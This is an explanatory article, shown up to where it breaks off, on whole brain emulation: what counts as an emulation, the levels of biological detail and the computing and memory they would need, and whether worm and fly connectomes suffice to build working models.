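# Whole brain emulation: when it could arrive, how fast it could run, and what body and environment it needs

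## What a whole brain emulation is and what it takes to make one

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies an entire brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, or, by the stricter standards described below, even a worm's. Much of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford University. If a human emulation were built, neuroscientists could experiment on it at will, and employers could copy it to get more workers. People who study the idea disagree about when a human emulation could arrive, how fast it would run, and how much of a body and surrounding world it would need.

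A brain processes information mainly through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. When a neuron receives enough input, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike runs down a long fibre to the neuron's synapses, which are its junctions with other cells. There, the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Activity also changes the synapses, strengthening some and removing others. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and learning depends on it.

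A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) lists complete connectomes for *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. A human has 86 billion, joined by 170 trillion synapses according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see the synapses is about a cubic millimetre.

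### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another. It reproduces what the other machine's processor and memory did with the stored bits, but not the electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. For them, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

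They give a formal version too. Treat the brain as a system with an internal state x, which receives inputs I and produces outputs O. From one moment to the next,

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the brain's internal dynamics, and g turns the current state into behaviour. A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once the model's states are paired with the brain's. This extra condition rules out a model that gets its outputs right only through a clever choice of G.

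A model of a brain probably can't meet the strict definition, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, where tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original behave differently. So Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated person would then do something the original might well have done next, but not exactly what the original did.

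Zanichelli and colleagues make the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the brain that wrote it. More text would improve the imitation, but the model would still be a simulation because nothing inside it corresponds to the writer's neurons.

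For a digital worm there is a plain practical test in Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. Poke the model or shine a light on it, and it should respond as the real worm would, and it should go on doing so without its errors piling up. (The magazine's word for a model that passes is "simulation". Usage is loose, and it's worth checking what a given author means.)

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues set out the minimum requirements for what they call a "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, include a diversity of cell types, treat each neuron as at least a point neuron (a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires), and run at the timescale of spikes. They define "whole brain" there as at least 95% of the neurons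 across 95% of the brain's volume, though the full-length report puts the neuron threshold at 90%. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, because it may still predict the real brain badly.

Those five requirements leave out plasticity, so a model could meet them all and be unable to learn anything. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires more for what he calls biologically faithful emulation: connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators (chemicals that change how many neurons respond) and a virtual body. The company Eon Systems has described its fruit fly model, which drives a simulated body, as a "whole-brain emulation", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Whether the term fits depends on which definition is used.

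A model can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation of one. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times too few. Without an accurate connectome, the model falls below even the minimal standard. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny making the same point about a German project: models can reach the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

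### From a brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into software, and running the software. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat recording live activity as a separate part of the work, because wiring alone doesn't show how strongly or how often neurons fire.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals with electrodes or microscopes. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time. Microscopes can record up to a million neurons in a mouse if the neurons are engineered to glow when active, but too slowly to distinguish single spikes. Nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal at once. The best coverage so far is about half the neurons of the worm and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish.

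Technicians map the wiring from dead tissue. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and line up the images. The process destroys the brain, so if a scan misses something important, it can't be repeated on the same brain.

Translation then consists largely of discarding data. A scan of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 10²¹ bytes, but modellers need only a few petabytes of structured information from it, several hundred thousand times less. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. Schons estimates that correction takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, though newer software is quickly reducing these times. Modellers then write equations for each neuron. Even a simple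 neuron has hundreds of parameters, which modellers adjust until the digital neurons fire like the recorded ones.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* splits the problem differently, into the state of one particular brain and the rules by which neurons respond and change. An emulation needs both, because a scan without the rules captures only a single moment, and the rules without a scan don't describe any particular person. If most differences between people lie in their wiring, as the memo states, scientists could work out most of the rules once but would need a new scan for each person.

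The last step is to connect the brain model to a body and an environment, since it can't sense or move anything on its own. In Sandberg and Bostrom's setup, a body simulator turns the brain model's motor signals into muscle contractions. An environment simulator then computes what happens next in the virtual world, and the resulting sensations travel back through the body to the brain. A robot can replace the simulated body. Either way, researchers can now compare the model's behaviour with the animal's, and any differences can suggest which measurements they still need to take.

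### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in brain emulation, from a good inventory of the brain's parts to a person who wakes up in a computer.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
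| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for each object in the brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
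| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role such as a job and, at the limit, to pass for the original with outsiders who know that person |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Survival, in the sense that the emulation is a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are data and should not be called emulations. Level 3 is fairly modest. Level 4 is a much bigger step than its place in the middle suggests, because it includes learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that most existing models keep their synapses fixed. Such models can't reach level 4, however lifelike they are in the first minute. Level 5 can be tested in animals by training one, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation remembers what the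 animal learned.

The three parts of level 6 don't form a sequence. An emulation might hold down a job without anyone knowing whether it feels anything, and it might have experiences without being the person whose brain was the template. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is unclear how the three parts relate or whether success at levels 4 and 5 would also produce them, and they limit their roadmap to levels 1 to 5.

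### Any human brain, or one person's

Forecasts cause a good deal of confusion because some forecasters mean level 4 and others mean level 5. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a first human emulation, with error bars of 20 to 50 further years. He says this date is not for emulating a specific individual with memories and personality. He expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough.

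Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists and defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the biological brain it copies. The median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125. The 75-odd years between these two dates must partly reflect disagreement about how hard the science is. The gap is also partly due to asking about a harder goal, but we can't tell from the dates how much.

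Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce a particular animal's long-term memory behaviour, given a detailed structural map of that animal's brain. The median estimate was 40% if the recordings of live activity came only from other members of the species, and 62% with recordings from the same animal.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 terms are slightly awkward here, because they call level 4 "species generic brain emulation" but also write that a model built from general data on a species is not a true emulation, since it copies no individual. The two statements are consistent if level 4 describes a scan of an actual brain that came out recognisably human but not recognisably Anna. On that reading, the pooled brain Schons expects would be a very good simulation by the 2008 rule. Schons calls it an emulation anyway, which seems reasonable if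 the model reproduces the causes of human behaviour in general. But making a generic emulation is a different achievement from making an individual one, so a predicted date for the first does not apply to the second.

### What has to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the assumptions on which the whole enterprise rests:

- Computability: a computer can calculate brain activity, or whatever it can't calculate makes no difference to behaviour.
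- No need to understand the whole brain (they call this "non-organicism"): it is enough to know the parts and how they interact.
- Scale separation: at some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, a model can replace smaller events with a summary and still behave correctly.
- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
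- Simulation tractability: a computer that somebody could actually build can run the model.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body.

Researchers later disputed which of these assumptions hold. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves qualify the second, since researchers need some understanding of what brain circuits do to know which data matter and whether a model is working. They treat scale separation as decisive because they consider whole brain emulation infeasible if no suitable level exists. They also hope that attempting emulation will test the assumptions, because a false one should produce a large mismatch between model and brain.

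None of the six is about consciousness. In their view, the levels up to 6a need no strong metaphysical commitments. Level 6b also requires multiple realizability, the premise that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. So someone can consistently expect an emulation to talk, learn and remember exactly as the original did, yet doubt that it would feel anything.

### Date, speed and body

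When an emulation arrives, how fast it runs and what body it has are separate questions, but an answer to one limits the answers to the others. Suppose the first human emulation runs at the speed of the Fudan model, which needed two minutes of computing for each second of brain time. If it controlled a robot that tripped, the robot would hit the floor in about half a second. The emulated brain would advance about four milliseconds in that time, which is enough for a few spikes but too short to put out a hand.

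Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated that if computing power is the bottleneck, early emulations will probably run slower than real time, which will limit how they interact with the physical world. A brain this slow needs a simulated body in a simulated world that slows down with it. Controlling a robot that can catch itself when it stumbles would take a machine that runs the same model 120 times faster, so anyone who requires such a robot should forecast a later date.

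## How much biological detail an emulation needs, and the computing that follows

The computing an emulation needs depends mostly on how much biological detail the model has to include. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules, far too many for a computer to track individually. Emulation is practical only if the brain has scale separation, so that a model can summarise most of the molecular activity.

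### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom contrast computer chips, where a model of the large scale is accurate by itself, with turbulent fluids, where predicting the large scale means simulating the small scale too. Electric currents in a chip fluctuate constantly, but the circuits respond only to whether a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1, so anyone who knows the bits and the logic can predict what a program will do next without knowing about the currents. In a turbulent fluid, swirls of every size push on one another, with no gap between large and small, so a tiny eddy can end up changing the whole flow.

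They suggest several places where the brain's scales might separate. At the synapse, a model might replace the chemistry with a simple rule for how strongly each spike affects the next cell. Inside a cell, it might track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could simulate the activity of small columns of cortex and leave out single neurons. A separation at the level of atoms is likely, but it would be little help because simulating every atom would take so much computing power.

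One experiment they cite found that stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses, so a very small disturbance can grow into a difference in behaviour. Any model made of individual neurons would include the one that was stimulated, so the result counts against models of whole brain regions but leaves open whether a model also needs proteins.

With complete wiring and activity data for a small animal, researchers could test whether its brain has scale separation by building a series of models, each more detailed than the last. If the prediction errors stopped shrinking once the models included ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms into and out of a neuron), a model at that level would be enough. If the errors kept shrinking with every added layer of detail, down to single molecules, and stayed larger than the brain's own noise until then, the brain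 would lack scale separation, as turbulence does, and emulation would be infeasible. A single failed model would be much weaker evidence of this, because its parameters might be wrong.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend roughly this programme for worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, with wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals. Nobody has completed it for any species, so the level of detail an emulation needs is still unknown.

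The level of detail needed may also depend on how long the emulation has to stay accurate. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment activity is fairly robust. Learning seems more delicate, since benzodiazepines, sedatives that act on one family of receptors, impair the formation of new memories. A model that left out receptor chemistry might therefore hold a conversation well but have trouble remembering it later. Scale separation could still hold, because one extra parameter per synapse might be enough to represent the chemistry, but researchers would first have to identify that parameter.

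### Eleven levels of detail

At the 2007 Oxford workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed ranking possible models by their level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted his ranking and estimated how much computing power most of the levels would need to run a human brain in real time. They multiplied the number of elements in the model by the operations each one needs per update and by the updates per second. The table gives these factors and their products.

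| Level | What the model represents | Things × operations × updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in early AI | no estimate | – | – |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | no estimate | – | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ × 1 × 10² | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | Single neurons that spike, and changing synapses | 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ | 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
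| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in pieces of neurons | 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10¹⁹ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| 8 | How proteins fit together into complexes | 10²⁰ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10²¹ × 10³ × 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
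| 10 | Single molecules | 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | – | – |

For level 4, the roadmap gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but its own factors multiply to 10¹⁹. (The printed figure happens to be close to the 1.7 × 10¹⁸ that a more recent count of 170 trillion synapses would require at the same rates.) For level 5, the roadmap gives 10²², which is right if each compartment needs a thousand operations at each of 10,000 steps per second. But it labels the thousand operations "per ms", which would make the total only 10²¹. The other rows and all the memory figures multiply correctly.

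In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others suspected that early emulations would need elements from levels 8 and 9, but expected mature ones to run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain required at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute probably required level 6 or finer.

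This consensus came from a small group giving opinions nearly twenty years ago, and it leaves a millionfold range in the computing required, from 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at level 4 to 10²⁵ FLOP/s at level 6.

Coarse models take little computing to run, but someone has to understand the brain well enough to write them. Nobody can write a level 1 model of a person, because that would require knowing how the person's thinking works. Scientists know the physics of molecules well, but molecular models are difficult because of the amount of calculation they need. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They expect atomic simulation to help brain emulation indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

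Sandberg and Bostrom also expect the first emulations to be more detailed than later ones, because researchers won't know which details they can leave out until they have a working emulation to experiment on.

### One calculation in full

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate how much computing two models need. The one that needs less uses a standard point neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire, in which the voltage rises with input, leaks away, and resets after a spike. Each spike arriving at a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve.

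The more computationally demanding model divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. Its synapses also draw on a limited stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers, so the tenth spike in a burst may have less effect than the first.

The five-compartment model of a human brain advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 updates per second. Each update takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse.

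- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 345 operations × 10⁴ updates = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 operations × 10⁴ updates = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total computation. A single synapse takes much less computation than a neuron, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron. Going back from neurons with compartments to point neurons would therefore reduce the total by at most 2%.

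The roadmap's figure for level 5 is about 700 times higher than the one above, mainly because it assumes far more compartments: 10¹⁵, or 10,000 per neuron. Both models belong to level 5, so a level only loosely determines how much computing an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues think five compartments are probably enough to capture the computing that neurons do in their branches, but they acknowledge that very detailed models might need hundreds.

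The same method gives figures for smaller brains. The fly row below comes from multiplying the five-compartment model's requirements per neuron and per synapse by the number of each in the fly brain. The mouse FLOP/s and the mouse and human memory figures are ranges published by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | about 4.5 × 10¹² | under 1 gigabyte |
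| Mouse | 70 million | about 100 billion | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 170 trillion | about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 to 3 petabytes |

The memory ranges run from the less computationally demanding model to the more demanding one. A fly brain emulation fits on a single graphics processor with plenty of memory left over.

The mouse figures are uncertain by at least a factor of two. They imply about 100 billion synapses, but multiplying the synapse density in mouse cortex (500 million per cubic millimetre) by the volume of the whole brain gives over 200 billion. Neither count is clearly wrong, because other regions may well be less dense than cortex. The full-length report also gives a much lower figure for the mouse, about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which appears to include only the neurons.

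All these numbers are for running a finished model. Fitting its parameters to experimental data beforehand also takes computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much. Both of their models also leave out neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term plasticity, so an emulation built to either specification couldn't form new memories.

### Memory and data movement

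A human emulation is harder to run than a count of its operations suggests, because a processor can only work on data that has reached it, and moving the data is usually the slow part of running a brain model. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions an early example of the problem. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses of his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

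The problem has become worse because processors have improved much faster than memory, a gap engineers call the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that compounds to roughly 59,000-fold for processing, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for the links. Memory capacity has also lagged. The American supercomputer El Capitan (2024) has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator (2004) but only 540 times the memory.

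Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, is a convenient unit for seeing what the wall does to a brain model. It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 3 terabytes from it per second. It performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second. (Its much higher advertised speeds apply to multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, which AI models do constantly and brain models hardly at all, since each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others.)

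The five-compartment model of a human brain needs about 209,000 of these chips for the arithmetic. Each synapse takes 16 bytes to store, for a total of 2.7 petabytes, which fits in the memory of 34,000 chips. But the program also has to read all of that data at every step, 10,000 times a second. That comes to 27 million terabytes per second, which would take nine million chips. Reusing data already on the chip might cut the number tenfold, to 900,000, which is still more than the arithmetic needs.

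According to Schons, the same kind of delay slowed the Fudan University model, whose processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Nearly all of this traffic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times per second on average, so in a simulation with 10,000 steps per second, a typical synapse receives no spike in more than 99.9% of steps. Between spikes, its variables decay along known curves. An event-driven simulation therefore updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, working out in a single calculation how far the variables have decayed since the last one.

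This update is more complicated than an ordinary step and takes about 100 operations. But at one spike per second, the synapse needs only 100 operations per second, compared with 80,000 before. All 170 trillion synapses then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, one 800th as much as before.

The saving for the whole model is much smaller, because the neurons still need their 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The variables in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations change continuously, so modellers can't easily skip ahead from one event to the next. The total falls 44-fold, from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and neurons account for 95% of the new total. Even if synapses needed no computation at all, the total would fall only about 46-fold for a human brain and about ninefold for a fly, which has fewer synapses per neuron. The estimates used here therefore don't support Zanichelli and colleagues' claim that event-driven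 synapses save "several orders of magnitude" even with five-compartment neurons.

| What the chips have to do | H100s, updating every synapse at every step | H100s, updating synapses only on spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Hold the synapses in memory | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Read and rewrite the synapses | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |

The last entry accounts for spikes arriving at scattered locations. Chips read memory fastest in long, sequential runs, and scattered reads may reach only 10% to 30% of top speed. Moving the neurons' own data adds to the memory traffic. Even so, the requirement falls from millions of chips to tens of thousands. Memory capacity then becomes one of the tightest limits, because an idle synapse takes up as much memory as a busy one.

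Capacity leads to an estimate of the number of chips for one human emulation running in real time:

1. The model above stores 2.7 petabytes. To learn, each synapse also has to keep a record of its recent activity and its lasting changes. That roughly doubles the total, to about 5.4 petabytes.
2. Storing most of the values as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers brings it down to about 3.5 petabytes. The saving is less than half because the addresses that record which neuron connects to which still need 32 bits.
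3. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 H100s.
4. Many synapses are very weak, and deleting the weakest might shrink the total to 2 petabytes, or to 1 petabyte with more aggressive cuts. Those would take about 25,000 and 12,500 chips.

Rounded off, the range is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. The upper end is better supported than the lower, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after losing half or more of its synapses. If the variables for learning need full 32-bit precision, the number rises to about 56,000. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest neurons would need 20,000 graphics processors, and a mouse brain about 20. Those figures also fit the memory requirement, since 20,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 1.6 petabytes.

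Neuromorphic chips build the event-driven approach into hardware. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do work only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That is about as many synapses as a mouse brain has, and matching the human brain's synapse count would take more than 1,300 such systems. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the event-driven approach has less of an advantage in densely connected networks with frequent firing, where keeping track of the events takes a lot of computing.

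### Doing the same work without copying the brain

Other estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower. For the best known, Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough for a machine to perform the tasks a human brain can perform, by any method. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, which is 14,000 times less than the five-compartment model needs when it updates every synapse at every step. An H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the dense multiplication that suits AI models, so by his estimate a single chip might have the raw speed to do a brain's work, while an emulation would fill a data centre.

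Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks, which gave him a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also scaled up from the computation needed for functions that artificial systems can already approximate, such as those of the retina and the visual cortex. For an upper bound, he used the brain's energy supply, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. He puts the chance that matching the brain's task performance requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

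Some of the gap between Carlsmith's figure and the emulation figures comes from different ways of counting computation. Event-driven simulation of the synapses takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within his range. The emulation exceeds that range because it models neurons in detail, with five sets of ion-channel equations per cell and 10,000 updates per second. If simpler neuron models turned out to behave the same way, the two estimates would be closer.

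The rest of the gap would remain, because a task often has a solution that takes less computation than the one the brain uses. Suppose someone takes ten seconds to multiply 17 by 24 in their head. Emulating those ten seconds by updating every synapse at every step takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, while a processor can multiply the two numbers in one. An emulation can't take that shortcut, because it would skip the process that produced the answer in the person, along with the hesitation, the occasional mistake and the memory of having done the calculation.

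A brain emulation might be able to skip some biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulator of an ordinary computer can run a calculation directly on its host machine, without reproducing every internal step of the original. A brain emulation could do the same with any part of the brain that affects the rest only through its output. Nobody has yet shown which parts, if any, meet that condition.

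Carlsmith's estimate, as he makes clear, assumes that memory and communication are never the bottleneck and that the right software already exists. The first assumption is in doubt for an emulation. The estimate is a reasonable starting point for thinking about AI, but it doesn't measure the computing needed to emulate a person, though people sometimes quote it as if it did.

### The largest machines

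By these estimates, the biggest computers already have the capacity for one human emulation at the level of the five-compartment model. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and a model that learns needs 3.5 petabytes. Its speed is about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is about three times the roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ needed by an event-driven version with learning, but only an eighth of what the model needs if every synapse updates at every step.

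Colossus, a cluster that the AI company xAI assembled in 2024, began with 100,000 H100s, which together have 8 petabytes of memory and perform about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ ordinary operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues put its speed at over 10²⁰, but that figure is for dense matrix multiplication, and a brain model would get less than a tenth of it. The capacity of Colossus is therefore closer to what a human brain emulation needs than their comparison suggests. It has half the capacity needed if every synapse updates at every step, and ample capacity if synapses update only when spikes occur. AI companies have since built larger clusters. An emulation's actual speed on such machines would also depend on the links between chips.

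Adding biological detail quickly raises an emulation's computing needs beyond the world's supply of AI chips. That supply should equal about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, according to a forecast based on chip production, and could perform about 2.7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations per second. This would cover the arithmetic for many emulations with five compartments per neuron, but only about a quarter of what one brain needs at the roadmap's level 5, which has 10,000 compartments per neuron. At level 6, which was still within the workshop's consensus, one brain would need nearly 4,000 times the world's supply.

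## Whether a map of the brain is enough to make a working model

The main objection to brain emulation from neuroscience grants that someone may eventually map a whole human brain. It runs roughly like this:

- An animal's behaviour depends on properties of its neurons and synapses that a wiring map doesn't show.
- Nobody can yet measure those properties across a whole brain.
- So scanning a brain does not produce an emulation of it.

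The review *Connectomes* lists what modellers have to add to a wiring diagram before it will run: whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, how a neuron combines inputs that arrive on different branches, and how easily the neuron fires. Almost everyone agrees that these details matter, but they disagree about how much of an animal's behaviour the wiring already determines and whether researchers can recover the rest.

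### The worm that nobody has emulated

White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between cells. Forty years later, there is still no accepted emulation of it. Computing power was never the obstacle, since Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

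Several groups have tried to turn the map of the worm C. elegans's neurons into a working model. In 2005 the Virtual C. elegans project simulated the worm's motor control, using machine learning to guess the electrical properties that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, modelled the animal from ion channels up to muscles. Researchers had recorded only a few of the worm's channels, so the team estimated many of the model's values from other species. The model can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find food by smell. Zanichelli and colleagues think these projects came too early, because they had a map but hardly any recordings of the neurons' activity.

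The worm is an awkward animal to record. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings almost twice that distance every second as it crawls, while its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Most of its neurons probably don't fire spikes. They pass on graded voltages, and the changes are often too small for current voltage sensors to pick out reliably. Electrodes can measure them precisely, but only in one or a few cells of a dissected worm. In 2023 Atanas and colleagues filmed calcium, which rises in a neuron when it is active, in about 60 freely moving worms. They followed about 150 neurons, half the nervous system, for 16 minutes per worm at fewer than two frames a second. (Schons gives less than a third as the best coverage for freely moving worms, which is hard to square with this dataset.)

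Even with better coverage, a working model would need a lot more data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Judging by how fast the errors shrank as the data grew, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The connectome also misses the chemical signals that neurons send to cells they have no synapse with. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on worm neurons and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, because of these chemical signals, activity often took routes the wiring didn't predict. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry many of these signals, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

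The worm is good evidence that a wiring map isn't sufficient, but weaker evidence about larger brains. Some of the difficulty is specific to the worm, which relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses and has few neurons that spike. A fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons, yet models of its brain have done better, which suggests that difficulty doesn't simply grow with size. But neuropeptides, which carry signals outside synapses, are common in other animals too. The difficulty of recording the worm's neurons is also no reason to expect a mouse or a human to be easier, because researchers record a far smaller share of those brains.

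### What wiring predicts in flies and fish

The best evidence that wiring carries a lot of information comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons, most of the fly's brain, and gave every one of them the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

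Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it is receiving. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. This change then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and v responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when it reaches −45. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to receive a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

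The synapse counts came from the connectome. Software had predicted from the microscope images which transmitter each neuron uses, and Shiu and colleagues inferred from that whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. They took the other values from earlier work, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, firing 100 times a second, would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

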